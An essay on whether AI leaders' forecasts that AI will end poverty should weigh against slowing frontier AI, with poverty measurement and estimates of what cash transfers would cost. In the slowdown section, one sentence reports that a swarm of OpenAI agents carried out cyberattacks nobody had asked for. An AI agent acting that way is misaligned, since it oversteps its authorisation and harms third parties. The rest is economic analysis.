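# How much weight claims that AI will end poverty deserve in arguments about AI risk

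## The claims, the argument they serve and how poverty is measured

Several leaders of artificial intelligence (AI) companies have predicted that AI will, or at least could, end poverty. These predictions also play a part in a dispute about AI safety. Many AI researchers, and some of the same executives, think that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent disaster on a comparable scale. Those who take the danger most seriously want to slow work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. Their opponents answer that delay also hurts people, most of all the world's poorest. If AI is going to end poverty, a year's delay means another year of poverty for hundreds of millions of people.

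How much that answer should count depends on whether the forecast is any good, and the forecasters' own words are the place to start.

### What AI leaders have said

The oldest and mildest of the well-known statements came from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, at the Bloomberg Technology Summit in 2023. He said it would "be good to end poverty", then added, "But we're going to have to manage the risk to get there." Virgin Radio Dubai introduced the remarks as a claim that AI's advantages outweigh its drawbacks and could even end poverty, but in the quoted words Altman only called ending poverty a good goal and said that reaching it would require managing the risk.

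Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, came closest to giving a number. In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei described a "dream scenario" in which the developing world's economies grow by 20% a year, half from AI-enabled economic decisions and half from the natural spread of technologies that AI had accelerated. By comparison, consumption in East Asia and the Pacific grew by a little over 6% a year across most of the population between 2000 and 2019, according to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*, and no other region came near that rate. Amodei presented the 20% as a goal, wrote that catch-up growth in poor countries would not happen automatically, and thought it would be close to a moral failure if it did not happen.

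In an interview in early 2026, Amodei said that growth "will come very easily" with powerful AI but that distributing the benefits and wealth will not (discussed in The Korea Times, *Growth is really easy; it's the distribution that's hard*, 2026). That February, at a summit in India, Amodei said that the benefits of AI are more pronounced in the Global South than anywhere else, provided that the systems are safe and stay under human control (Outlook Business, *Benefits of AI to Be Bigger for Global South, India*, 2026). Both statements can be true only if someone solves the distribution problem. By August, Amodei was conceding that the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that they have not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world (Fortune, 2026).

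Elon Musk, who heads Tesla, SpaceX and the AI company xAI, attached no conditions to his prediction. He told a US–Saudi investment forum in November 2025 that "AI and humanoid robots will actually eliminate poverty", that robots would make everyone wealthy and that money would become irrelevant. Boak (2025), in *'Yes, it is an ambitious, crazy thing'*, reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who was on the same stage, went no further than saying that everybody's job will be different. At the White House on 29 September 2026, Musk forecast an "age of abundance" with a "universal high income" and better medical care for everyone in the world than anyone in the room then had. Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk*, lists breakthroughs that would have to arrive together for this to happen, including cheap and reliable humanoid robots, far more automated manufacturing, and plentiful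 energy and computing power.

Other claims from late 2026 are more careful or are about something else. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said in October that AI could lift US output from about $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Co-Founder Claims AI Could Add Trillions To U.S. GDP* (2026). That is about 10% growth a year, but in the world's richest large economy rather than among the poor. Miliband (2026), in *Who Will Benefit From the AI Revolution?*, argued that the technology making fortunes in Silicon Valley "can also deliver help to the least fortunate". Bill Gates told the Gates Foundation's annual gathering in September that "increased generosity" and "the smart use of AI" could together speed up the fight against inequality. Pollard (2026), in *Bill Gates pushes for 'smart use' of AI*, reported the speech and noted that 26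 of the 34 wealthiest nations had cut development aid the year before. A week earlier, the foundation had warned that AI could widen inequality and pledged $1 billion to expand access to it, according to ABC News' *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality; pledges $1B to expand access* (2026). World Bank officials have put their hopes in compact models that run on phones in local languages, according to Stan (2026), in *World Bank backs 'small AI' for developing countries*.

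Neither Altman nor Musk said what kind of poverty he meant. An American family below the official US poverty line and a farming family in Mozambique are poor in very different senses, and an invention that helps one may do nothing for the other. Both men also said little about how AI would end poverty. Sceptics often ask, reasonably, how the money that AI companies earn would reach the poor. People in poor countries could use AI themselves and earn more, AI could make medicines, advice and other goods so cheap that a small income buys much more, or the owners of AI and the governments that tax them could give some of the money away. Amodei's essay relies on the first two of these routes, and Musk's abundance seems to rest mostly on cheap goods. The evidence for each route is different, so a forecast that doesn't specify one is hard to check.

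### The argument against slowing down

People who invoke the poor against a slowdown rarely spell out the whole argument. It needs four premises:

1. Frontier AI will raise output greatly.
2. The gains will reach the poorest people.
3. Nothing cheaper or sooner would do the same for them.
4. A slowdown postpones the gains by its full length.

If all four hold, a slowdown keeps very poor people poor for as long as it lasts, and anyone who proposes one has to weigh that harm against the risk the slowdown reduces. If any of them fails, the harm is smaller, though not necessarily zero. The argument therefore depends on the *counterfactual benefit* of frontier AI, which is what poor people would lose through a delay, not counting gains they would have had anyway.

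Most of the company leaders' confidence is in the first premise. Clark's figure is only about output. On the second premise, Amodei has already granted the main point, that growth and distribution are separate problems and distribution is the harder one. World Bank figures show that since 1990 the average person's consumption has risen by about 70% worldwide, but that of the extremely poor by only 10%. This comparison understates the gains of people who were poor in 1990, because anyone who prospers leaves the group, and the average among those who remain can barely rise however much growth helps the poor. World Bank economists say in the same source that hundreds of millions of people did escape extreme poverty.

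The third premise gets the least attention, perhaps because it has nothing to do with AI. If rich countries could end extreme poverty with money they already have, then ending it doesn't require new technology, and an AI slowdown isn't what keeps people poor. A defender of AI can reasonably reply that rich countries have had the money for a long time and have not sent it.

Critics can attack the fourth premise from both sides. Mark Suzman, chief executive of the Gates Foundation, told Pollard that even if AI "was frozen right now", the foundation would want to build language data for poor communities and make it work with existing tools. A good part of the benefit may therefore come from models that a slowdown would leave in use. By contrast, wolajacy (2026) uses a chart from the policy researcher Séb Krier in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* to argue that a pause would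 probably bring on an AI winter, a long collapse of investment. If so, a two-year pause could delay progress by far more than two years.

The sections that follow test these premises against the evidence.

### What a slowdown would mean in late 2026

Altman, Amodei and Musk, who made the best-known claims about poverty, all came out in favour of slowing AI development in September 2026. Amodei did so first, and EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) reported that the other two agreed. President Trump rejected the idea, but his reason was fear of losing ground to China. So it would be wrong to assume that all three men meant their poverty claims as arguments against any delay.

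Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for the change of mind. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. The plan has three steps. Independent evaluators would get employee-like access inside each company. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Governments would then seek a global agreement. Amodei insisted that pacing does not mean halting, and hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability and use it to make them safe.

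Amodei (2026) followed in November with principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei counts poverty reduction among AI's benefits, and partly because of those benefits calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The essay's most concrete proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the next generation. Anthropic promised to try a 14-day version itself.

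Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that such measures would gain little time. He uses the group's model of AI progress, and the figures below are medians from wide ranges. He also assumes, generously, that companies would apply the waiting period to every improvement in their models.

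| Proposal | Delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one large training run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive, probably a slight underestimate (Lifland) |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) |
| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months, for the same two milestones (Lifland) |
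| Coordinated pacing | A year or two, as a hope (Amodei) |
| Pause on AI research and development, then an international deal | Many years, if the deal holds (Lifland) |

The last row is what Lifland's own group wants. The group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown with China, because it thinks making the risk very small will take many years. Among politicians, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and US Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed backed a pause in development, according to Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026).

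The delays in that table vary widely in length, and the difference matters a great deal for the poor. An objection that works against a ten-year delay may have almost no force against a two-month one. Here, a slowdown of any length delays the development of more capable models but leaves released models in use.

### Counting the poor

Most research on ending poverty uses the World Bank's international poverty line, which defines *extreme poverty* as living on less than $3.00 a day in 2021 prices. The Bank counts people below the line using household surveys of consumption or of income after taxes and benefits. The measure includes the estimated value of food that farmers grow and eat themselves (Our World in Data, *Total population living in extreme poverty by world region*, 2026), so a farmer is not counted as poor just because they handle almost no cash. Mahler (2026), in the World Bank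 atlas *Extreme Poverty*, calls the definition austere and links life below the line with unmet needs for food and shelter.

The poverty line of $3.00 a day is in *purchasing power parity* (PPP) dollars, which are adjusted so that a dollar buys the same goods everywhere. The adjustment matters because prices are lower in poor countries, especially for things that people cannot trade across borders, such as haircuts and rented rooms. If goods that cost $3.00 in the United States cost only $1.20 in a poor country at the market exchange rate, a person there with $1.20 a day in local money is exactly on the line. Economists call the $1.20, converted at the market rate, a *nominal* amount. Aid budgets and company profits are also in nominal dollars, so comparing them with the cost of ending poverty in PPP dollars makes poverty look far more expensive to end than it is.

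The World Bank first set its extreme poverty line at $1 a day in 1990, and from 2022 to June 2025 the line was $2.15 in 2017 prices. The Bank then adopted new international price data, household surveys and national poverty lines together, and raised the line to $3.00. HumanProgress reports that this increased the estimate for 2022 from 713 million people to 838 million, and the *poverty rate*, the share of people below the line, from 9.0% to 10.5%. Our World in Data researchers explain in IntelliNews' *Extreme poverty falling steadily* that the count rose because the line did, and that the new data put the incomes of the world's poorest higher than before. Any cost estimate from before mid-2025 therefore covers lifting fewer people to a lower line.

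World Bank (2026) puts the count for 2024, the latest year with enough survey data, at 824 million people, or 10.1% of the world. The projection for 2026 is 9.8%, or 811 million people according to the World Bank's *Poverty* page, down from around 2.3 billion in 1990. These numbers are less certain than they look. Between March and September 2026, the Bank's statisticians cut the 2024 estimate by 22.5 million, mainly because a new survey in South Asia replaced an extrapolation. That revision is larger than the fall of about 13 million that they project from 2024 to 2026.

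Progress against extreme poverty has nearly stopped, so nobody can assume it would soon end without AI. This supports those who give AI's benefits heavy weight. The Bank's 2026 poverty report projects more extremely poor people in 2030 than today unless growth per person picks up. Mahler finds that if countries stay on their present paths, the rate will climb to about 15% by 2050, with over 600 million more people in extreme poverty. About half of the world's poor live in just eight countries, and in five of these (Nigeria, Ethiopia, Mozambique, Pakistan and Sudan) poverty has increased over the past decade. But Mahler names conflict, poor economic management and corruption among the root causes, and it is not obvious how a more capable AI model would help end a civil war.

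Other measures give different totals. The World Bank also publishes poverty rates at $4.20 and $8.30 a day. The United Nations Development Programme counts people in "acute" poverty by what they lack, such as schooling, clean water and electricity. Its 2026 index counts 1.2 billion people, 51.5 million more than a year earlier and the first rise since the index began in 2010 (The Straits Times, *Global poverty index rises for first time since its 2010 creation*, 2026). Cash could lift a family above the $3.00 line but leave it without a school or piped water. AI tutoring on a cheap phone might improve a child's schooling without lifting the family above that line. Musk's promise of better medical care for everyone concerns the kind of deprivation the United Nations measures, and it could come true while hundreds of millions of people still lived on less than $3.00 a day.

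A poverty rate also counts someone living on $2.90 a day the same as someone living on $1.00, because it doesn't measure how far below the line they are. The *poverty gap* is the total amount by which poor people's consumption falls short of the line. On the World Bank's figures for 2026, the average person in extreme poverty consumes $1.95 a day, which is $1.05 below the line. Across 811 million people, the gap is roughly $310 billion a year in PPP dollars, or about half of one per cent of what the world's people consume.

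If that person's $1.95 a day grew by 20% a year, the rate in Amodei's dream scenario, it would pass $3.00 in under two and a half years. At 2% a year it would take about 22 years. Both figures assume that the growth reaches that particular person. The $310 billion is the cost of ending extreme poverty only if someone could find each poor person and hand over exactly the missing amount.

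## Cost estimates that add up the poverty gap

The third premise of the argument against a slowdown is that nothing cheaper or faster than frontier AI would do as much for the poor. The obvious alternative is giving poor people cash, so the first question is how much it would cost to lift everyone over the poverty line that way.

For decades, economists have estimated what it would cost to end poverty. Their lowest estimates are less than 0.1% of world output a year, and others are several times that. Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Some economists count the cash that poor people lack, and others count the investment or public services that might make them less poor.

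### From a household survey to a global total

The simplest estimate starts with a national household survey. Interviewers ask a sample of families what they spent and what they grew and ate themselves. Statisticians convert the total into PPP dollars a day and divide it by the number of people in the household. This assumes everyone in a family consumes the same amount, so a wife who eats less than her husband doesn't show up as poorer.

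Statisticians next calculate each person's shortfall, which is the distance up to the poverty line for anyone below it and zero for everyone else. They then scale up from the sample. If the survey reached one household in every thousand, each surveyed household represents a thousand. A family of five whose members are each 40 cents a day short needs $2 a day, so it adds $2,000 a day to the national total.

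Economists usually write the result as a formula:

annual gap = 365 × N × z × PG

Here N is the whole population, z is the poverty line in dollars a day, and PG is the *poverty gap index*, the average shortfall across all N people as a share of the line. Multiplying PG by z gives the average daily shortfall in dollars. Multiplying that by N gives the national total for one day, and multiplying by 365 gives the total for a year.

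Suppose a country has two people, who consume $1.50 and $2.00 a day, and the poverty line is $2.15. They are 65 cents and 15 cents short, so the gap is $0.80 a day, or $292 a year in PPP dollars. The formula gives the same answer: the shortfalls are about 30% and 7% of the line, PG is their average of 18.6%, and 365 × 2 × $2.15 × 0.186 is $292. If a third person joins who consumes $5 a day, N rises to three and PG falls to 12.4%, but the gap is still $292 because the newcomer is above the line.

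If local prices are 40% of American prices, a donor can fill this $292 gap with about $117 at the market exchange rate, which buys locally what $292 buys in the United States. This conversion lowers the cost estimate more than any other step.

### What the totals come to

Sahoo and colleagues (2026), in *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, added up every country's gap in this way and put the global total for 2023 at 0.08% of world GDP, using the old $2.15 line. World GDP was about $107 trillion, so that is around $86 billion. Sumner and Yusuf (2024), in *New estimates of the cost of ending poverty and its global distribution*, used the same line and estimated $67 billion for 2022, or 0.07% of global income. The two figures are for different years and use different exchange rates, and Sumner and Yusuf left out countries with fewer than a million people, but the $19 billion difference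 does not affect the argument about AI.

Sumner and Yusuf's estimate is about $95 a year for each of 708 million people, or about $67 billion in nominal dollars. That is about two-fifths of the $171 billion PPP total, as in the example above. If that ratio still roughly holds, closing the $310 billion PPP gap at today's $3.00 line would cost about $120 billion in nominal dollars, or 0.1 per cent of world output.

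The choice of poverty line affects the estimate far more than the choice of exchange rate. Sumner and Yusuf think $2.15 a day is too low and prefer $3.65, the predecessor of the World Bank's current $4.20 line. They point out that most extremely poor people live in lower-middle-income countries, where $3.65 is typical of national poverty lines. Across countries, poverty rates at $3.65 also match the United Nations' count of people who lack schooling, clean water and the like more closely than rates at $2.15 do. At $3.65, the estimated cost is $324 billion a year.

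Raising the poverty line from $2.15 to $3.65 a day makes the gap nearly five times as expensive to close, though only two and a half times as many people count as poor. The 708 million people already below $2.15 each need another $1.50 a day, which comes to about $390 billion a year in PPP dollars, more than twice the original gap. The roughly 1.1 billion people newly counted as poor add only about $280 billion, because most of them are not far below $3.65.

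Sumner and Yusuf compared these sums with foreign aid. Governments gave $224 billion in 2023, of which $31 billion went on housing refugees in the donor countries. Closing the gap at $2.15 would have taken about a third of the rest. If rich countries had met their old promise to give 0.7% of their income, they would have given $424 billion, more than enough to close the gap at $3.65 too. This is the best evidence so far against the third premise, since on these figures the money already exists and the sums are small. But Sumner and Yusuf call the estimate a minimum, and it is the cost of a transfer that no government knows how to make.

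### Pricing growth and public services instead

Older cost estimates were based on economic growth rather than cash transfers. Researchers calculated how fast poor economies would have to grow to meet a poverty target, and then how much aid that growth would require.

In *Goals for Development*, a World Bank paper, Devarajan, Miller and Swanson (2002) estimated the cost of meeting the first of the Millennium Development Goals, the targets that the United Nations set for 2015. That goal was to halve the 1990 rate of extreme poverty, then defined as living on less than about a dollar a day, so their figure is not the cost of ending poverty. For each country, they assumed that the existing income distribution would keep its shape and calculated how fast average income had to grow for the poverty rate to fall by half.

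To get from growth to aid they used a "two-gap" model, the standard tool of development banks in the 1960s and 1970s. In the simple version they used, output grows when a country invests, and the incremental capital-output ratio (ICOR) is the number of dollars of investment it takes to raise yearly output by one dollar. Investment comes from domestic savings, foreign aid and other foreign money. The aid a country needs is then whatever is left over:

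aid = (growth per person + population growth) × GDP × ICOR − savings − other inflows

If a country with a GDP of $10 billion has population growth of 2% a year and needs income per person to grow by 3%, its output must rise by 5%, or $500 million. Where data were missing, Devarajan and colleagues assumed a savings rate of 7.5% and an ICOR of 7, meaning that each extra dollar of annual output takes $7 of investment. The country must then invest $3.5 billion, of which its own savings cover $750 million. If other foreign money brings in $250 million, aid has to supply the remaining $2.5 billion, a quarter of GDP. With an ICOR of 10, which they gave to countries whose output had stagnated, the aid needed rises to $4 billion, or 40% of GDP. A different guess about the ICOR can therefore raise the answer by more than half. The answer can also be absurd, since research that Devarajan and colleagues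 cite suggested that aid stops adding to growth at around 30% of GDP even in well-run developing countries, and at around 6% in those with very weak institutions.

One estimate came to $54–62 billion a year in extra aid, which would have roughly doubled what donors were giving at the time. The lower end assumes that 22 countries with poor economic policies improve them.

Devarajan and colleagues called their estimate "a highly speculative exercise", for good reasons. Countries differ greatly in how well they use aid, the link between aid and results is uncertain, and the income data were weakest in the poorest countries. The model assumes that aid leaves savings rates and the incremental capital-output ratio unchanged, and that the poor share equally in growth. They also cited published criticism of the two-gap model, some of it by Devarajan, but used the model because it was transparent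 and worked for many countries at once. They preferred to describe the result as the likely cost incurred while the goals were being met, because they did not believe money alone would meet them.

Other economists replaced the investment model with regressions. They compared the growth rates of many countries with the aid each had received, estimated how much growth an extra dollar of aid seemed to produce, and worked backwards from the target to the aid needed. Sahoo and colleagues doubt that this was an improvement, and quote an earlier judgment that using such regressions to decide how to foster growth is "most likely a hopeless task". Countries that receive a lot of aid differ from others in many ways that also affect growth, and economists have long disputed whether aid raises growth at all.

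The most famous figure of the period comes from *Investing in Development*, the 2005 plan of the UN Millennium Project, an advisory body directed by the economist Jeffrey Sachs. The plan concluded that aid would have to rise from 0.25% of rich countries' income in 2003 to 0.54% in 2015. It covered all the Millennium Development Goals, and the income goal was still to halve extreme poverty, though people sometimes cite the figure as the price of ending poverty.

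Its method was also quite different from the World Bank's. Sachs's team listed the things a country would need, such as teachers, clinics, bed nets, fertiliser, water pipes and roads, and priced them in Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ghana, Tanzania and Uganda. The cost came to $70–80 a person in 2006, rising to $120–160 by 2015. The team subtracted what households and governments could pay, ambitiously assuming that governments would raise spending on the goals by as much as 4% of GDP, and called on donors for the rest. It then extended the results to other countries, leaving out those it judged too badly governed to use the money. The team described its global estimates as provisional and said that real costs could be worked out only country by country.

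Reddy and Heuty (2006), in *Achieving the Millennium Development Goals*, criticized both costings. They thought it unreasonable to assume that growth would raise all incomes by the same proportion, since inequality had risen in many countries, and they objected to fixed rules for turning growth into poverty reduction. Sachs's team assumed that 1% more income per person cuts the poverty rate by 1.4% of its level in every country, while the economists Paul Collier and David Dollar had assumed 2%. Halving poverty takes about 64% growth in income per person under the first assumption and about 41% under the second. Reddy and Heuty note that the actual ratio varies widely between countries and changes as poverty falls.

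Economists also often used general purchasing power parity (PPP) rates to estimate what a service would cost in one country from its cost in another. These rates are based mostly on prices in big cities and can be badly wrong for a rural clinic. And because better nutrition helps children both survive and learn, nobody can cleanly separate the costs of different goals and then add them up.

These criticisms matter for AI because most forecasts that AI will end poverty also assume that higher output will raise the incomes of the poorest. Development economists spent forty years trying to measure how much it does and found no ratio that holds everywhere. A forecast that leaves out this relationship is no more reliable than their estimates.

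The estimates side by side show how little they have in common:

| Estimate | What it prices | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sahoo and colleagues, poverty gap | Everyone up to $2.15 a day, 2023 | 0.08% of world GDP |
| Sumner and Yusuf, extreme poverty | Everyone up to $2.15 a day, 2022 | $67 billion; 0.12% of rich countries' income |
| Sumner and Yusuf, absolute poverty | Everyone up to $3.65 a day, 2022 | $324 billion; 0.56% of rich countries' income |
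| Devarajan and colleagues | Growth to halve dollar-a-day poverty by 2015 | $54–62 billion in extra aid |
| UN Millennium Project | Services and infrastructure for all the goals | $195 billion in total aid by 2015; 0.54% of rich countries' income |

The poverty gap estimates have one advantage over the other two. They rest on the fact that a person who receives a dollar has a dollar more to spend, so they don't depend on a theory of growth.

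### What the gap leaves out

The largest omission is the cost of finding the poor. Household surveys typically cover between 0.001% and 0.01% of a country's population, according to Sahoo and colleagues. In a country of 50 million, that is between 500 and 5,000 people. Such a survey can show that a tenth of the country is poor, but not whether a particular family is poor, or by how much. Surveying everyone regularly would be prohibitively expensive, and many people would give low answers once they knew that these brought more money. Any real scheme therefore has to guess who is poor, so it pays some people who aren't and gives others more than they need. When Sahoo and colleagues simulated schemes that guess from visible signs such as housing materials, cutting the global poverty rate to 1% cost 0.28% of world GDP, several times the gap.

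Delivery is a smaller problem. In the programmes that Sahoo and colleagues reviewed, registering a household costs about $1–3 once, and payment companies charge either a few cents per transfer or 1–3% of the amount. Even a 3% fee would add only $2 billion to Sumner and Yusuf's $67 billion. But these figures come from governments with working payment systems, and half of the gap at the $2.15 line is in fragile or conflict-affected countries. Where there are no identity records or mobile payments, somebody has to build them first, which may be impossible in a war zone at any price.

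Surveys also under-represent refugees and people displaced within their own countries, especially those in camps. Sahoo and colleagues put an upper limit on this omission by calculating the cost of paying the full $2.15 a day to every refugee and displaced person recorded by the United Nations. It came to 0.04% of world GDP, about half the size of the measured gap. The true figure must be lower, since many of these people have some income and surveys do reach some of them.

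Adding up the gap also assumes that a transfer doesn't change how much people consume from their own resources. If people worked less because they were receiving money, the gap would widen and the cost would rise. But Sahoo and colleagues cite evidence that transfers tend to increase work and earnings, so this assumption may make the estimate too high. Large inflows of foreign money can also push up a poor country's currency, so that each donated dollar buys less. Sachs's team estimated that a 20% rise in the real exchange rate over ten years would add 7–8% to the outside money needed, which is noticeable but manageable.

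A transfer that exactly fills the poverty gap leaves every recipient on the poverty line. Sumner and Yusuf found that around 2022 each 20-cent increase in the line added about 150 million people to the number counted as poor. A world that had closed the gap at $2.15 a day would still have well over a billion people living on less than $3.65, and a bad harvest could put many of them back below the lower line. People who promise that AI will "end poverty" presumably mean something better than that, so the gap is a fair estimate of the cost only for the most modest version of the promise.

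### A yearly bill or a single payment

All the poverty gap figures are for one year. A woman whose transfer brings her up to $2.15 a day this year will fall short again next year unless her own income has risen. Treating the yearly cost as a one-off makes ending poverty look far cheaper than it is.

To fund the payments permanently, a donor would need an endowment, a sum large enough for its investment returns to cover each year's bill. If the bill stays the same, the endowment is the annual cost divided by the rate of return after inflation. At a 4% return, Sumner and Yusuf's $67 billion a year requires about $1.7 trillion, and the rough $120 billion for today's $3.00 line requires $3 trillion. A fortune of $500 billion could close the $2.15 gap for about seven years, but its returns alone would cover less than a third of the gap each year.

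The size of the endowment also depends on whether poverty rises or falls. If the annual cost changes by a steady percentage, the endowment is the first year's cost divided by the rate of return minus that percentage. If ordinary growth shrinks the $67 billion bill by 3% a year, the endowment falls to a little under $1 trillion. If the bill instead grows by 2% a year, the endowment doubles to about $3.4 trillion. The larger sum is safer to plan for, because the World Bank projects that extreme poverty will stop falling and may rise by 2050. Those projections also strengthen the case for anything, including AI, that could raise poor people's own incomes, because a lasting increase in income would end the need for payments.

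A slowdown has to be compared with the yearly cost of closing the poverty gap. If frontier AI were about to close the gap, a year's delay would leave it open for one more year. Filling it with cash for that year would cost the yearly amount plus the expense of finding and reaching people.

A single payment might do more if donors gave it directly to poor households. Some families could invest a large sum in livestock or a shop, earn more on it than a fund manager would, and might then stay above the poverty line without further help. But Sahoo and colleagues warn that poverty is volatile. Households often cross the line in both directions, sometimes from month to month, so some families who need help next year will not have received the money this year.

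## Cost estimates that simulate a real transfer programme

Since surveys don't show which families are poor, any real programme has to guess. The September 2026 version of *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, by Roshni Sahoo, Joshua Blumenstock, Paul Niehaus, Leo Selker and Stefan Wager, estimates that a programme working this way would need $304 billion a year, or 0.28% of world GDP, to cut the global extreme poverty rate to 1%, measured at the old line of $2.15 a day.

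According to Levitt (2026), in *What a Moonshot to End Extreme Poverty Would Cost*, Niehaus is a co-founder and director of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, so one member of the team has an interest in cash looking affordable. But the team published its statistical procedures in advance and publicly logged later changes, which makes it harder to adjust a method until it gives the result the team would like.

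### Guessing who is poor

Many governments already guess which households are poor, using a *proxy means test*. Officials use a survey of what families consume and what their homes and belongings are like to work out which visible traits go with low consumption. They then record those traits for every household in the country, which is much quicker than asking what each one consumes. A formula predicts each household's consumption from its traits, and every household predicted to fall below a cut-off gets the same payment. At least fifty low- and middle-income countries use such tests, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026).

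Imagine a village of 100 people in which ten people each fall 50 cents a day short of the poverty line. If an official knew who the ten were, lifting them all to the line would cost $5 a day. An official who didn't know might instead pay everyone who lives under a thatched roof. Suppose thirty people do, and nine of them are poor. Giving all thirty 50 cents costs $15 a day, three times as much, and misses one poor person, who has a metal roof. The poverty rate still falls from 10% to 1%. A *universal basic income* of $2.15 a day for all 100 people would miss nobody and cost $215 a day.

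In a real village, poor people would fall short of the line by different amounts. Suppose five of the ten are 20 cents short and the other five are 80 cents short. With perfect knowledge, lifting all ten to the line would still cost $5. But the official can't tell the two groups apart, and has to pay all thirty people 80 cents to be sure of lifting the poorest to the line. That raises the total to $24. Most of the extra cost of a real programme comes from not knowing who is poor or how poor they are.

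The other 21 people living under thatched roofs are not rich, and the money they get isn't wasted. Someone on $2.30 a day who receives 50 cents more is better off, even though a poverty statistic doesn't measure the gain.

### How the algorithm sets the payments

Sahoo and colleagues let the payment vary by household. For any given budget, they look for the rule that leaves the smallest total shortfall, using only traits officials could observe.

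Consider a group of people who share the same traits, and suppose that 60% of them are below the line. If each gets one cent more, the cent reduces the poverty gap only for the 60% who need it, so a dollar spread over the group closes 60 cents of the gap. In a group where 20% are poor, a dollar closes only 20 cents. The official should therefore pay the first group until only 20% of it remains poor, and from then on pay both groups in a way that keeps their poverty rates equal. Extending this to every group gives a simple rule:

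payment = z − q

Here z is the poverty line, and q is the level of consumption that only a small share of people with those traits fall below. That share is the same for every group, and a larger budget makes it smaller. Groups whose q is above the line get nothing.

Suppose the official will accept 1% of any group staying poor. The survey might show that, among large families in thatched houses without electricity, 1% of people live on less than 85 cents a day. Everyone in such a family then gets $1.30 a day. A typical member, who lives on $1.60, needed only 55 cents to escape poverty. The programme pays the other 75 cents because the family could be one of the poorest.

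The team estimated q by training neural networks, a standard kind of machine-learning model, on the survey data. When the target is the level that 1% of people fall below, the training penalises a guess that is too high 99 times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount. This pushes the guess to the bottom of the range, whereas a proxy means test would put it in the middle.

The team could have aimed to reduce the poverty rate directly, since people usually quote that number, but an official who wants the rate to fall as fast as possible has a reason to neglect the poorest. Suppose that ten people are 10 cents short of the poverty line, an eleventh is $1 short, and there is $1 to spend. Paying the ten lifts ten people over the line, while paying the eleventh lifts only one. An official who aims to shrink the poverty gap and knows everyone's consumption would be indifferent, because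 either choice closes $1 of the gap. If the official can only estimate consumption, that aim favours the people who seem poorest. Ten cents for someone who seems close to the line may go to a person already above it and close none of the gap, while ten cents for someone who seems destitute will almost certainly count in full.

Sahoo and colleagues prove in general that when traits are imperfect guides to consumption, minimising the gap always directs at least as much extra money to the worse-off group as to the better-off one. Minimising the poverty rate does not guarantee this. In their data, the fairer rules were also slightly cheaper than rules aimed at the rate, for the same fall in the rate. This is probably because minimising the rate requires estimating how many people live at each exact level of consumption, which takes far more data than estimating a floor.

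Another worry is that poverty lines are arbitrary and that a planner who cares only about the line will misspend money. So the team also calculated the payments that would raise welfare most, on the usual assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to a poorer person. The poverty-minimising payments raised welfare 99% as much.

### What it costs in 34 countries

The team applied the method to household surveys from 34 countries, where 76% of the world's extremely poor people live. It used between 40 and 420 traits per country, such as roof material, water source, livestock, schooling and region. It left out ethnicity, religion and caste, along with anything officials would struggle to check, including income and phone ownership.

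A model can fit the households used to build it and still fail on others. To guard against this, the researchers used 60% of each survey to set the rule and tested it on the other 40%. They calculated the payment each test household would receive based on its traits, added it to the household's recorded consumption, and counted who was still poor. They had experimented freely with the Malawi data while developing the method, so that result is less trustworthy, although targeting did not look unusually successful there.

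Cutting the poverty rate from an average of 13% to 1% in all 34 countries would cost $211 billion a year in nominal 2023 dollars. The table compares this with other ways of reaching the same target at the $2.15 line. The figures marked "about" follow from percentages that Sahoo and colleagues report.

| Way of paying | Cost a year |
|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of everyone's consumption | $52 billion |
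| Payments that vary with household traits | $211 billion |
| One fixed payment per country, for eligible households only | about $290 billion |
| Payments based only on region and on town or countryside | about $305 billion |
| The same top-up for everyone in a country | about $370 billion |
| $2.15 a day for everyone | about $1.1 trillion |

Not knowing exactly how poor each household is therefore multiplies the cost by four. But a programme that estimates poverty from roofs and livestock still costs only 19% as much as a universal basic income.

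The programme's cost ranges from 1.3 times what it would be with perfect knowledge of who is poor in one country to 14.7 times in another. Finding poor people is hardest where they are rare. In India, where the survey puts the poverty rate at 2.3%, most payments based on a trait will go to someone who isn't poor. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo the rate is 84%, so almost any payment reaches a poor person. For some of the poorest countries, the team finds that giving everyone the same top-up costs little more than the best targeted scheme. Governments there could skip targeting, which is useful because the poorest countries also tend to have the weakest records.

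Existing programmes are far less generous than the simulated one. Mexico's Progresa and Pakistan's Benazir Income Support Programme paid roughly a fifth of what a poor household consumes, so someone on $1.50 a day would get about 30 cents and stay poor. When the team simulated a proxy means test with payments of this size, no budget reduced the poverty rate much. The same test with a larger payment, chosen from the data, did about as well as the more sophisticated rule with a fixed payment. At least by this measure, the main failing of present schemes is that they pay too little.

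### From 34 countries to the world

The researchers found that the ratio of real cost to poverty gap falls in roughly a straight line as a country's poverty rate rises. To get a global figure, they used this line to predict the cost in each country with usable data, based on the World Bank's 2023 estimates of its poverty gap and poverty rate. Countries such as France have almost no extreme poverty and pull the world average down, so a global rate of 1% requires only that no country exceeds 1.6%. The total is $304 billion, about an eighth of what the world spends on alcoholic drinks.

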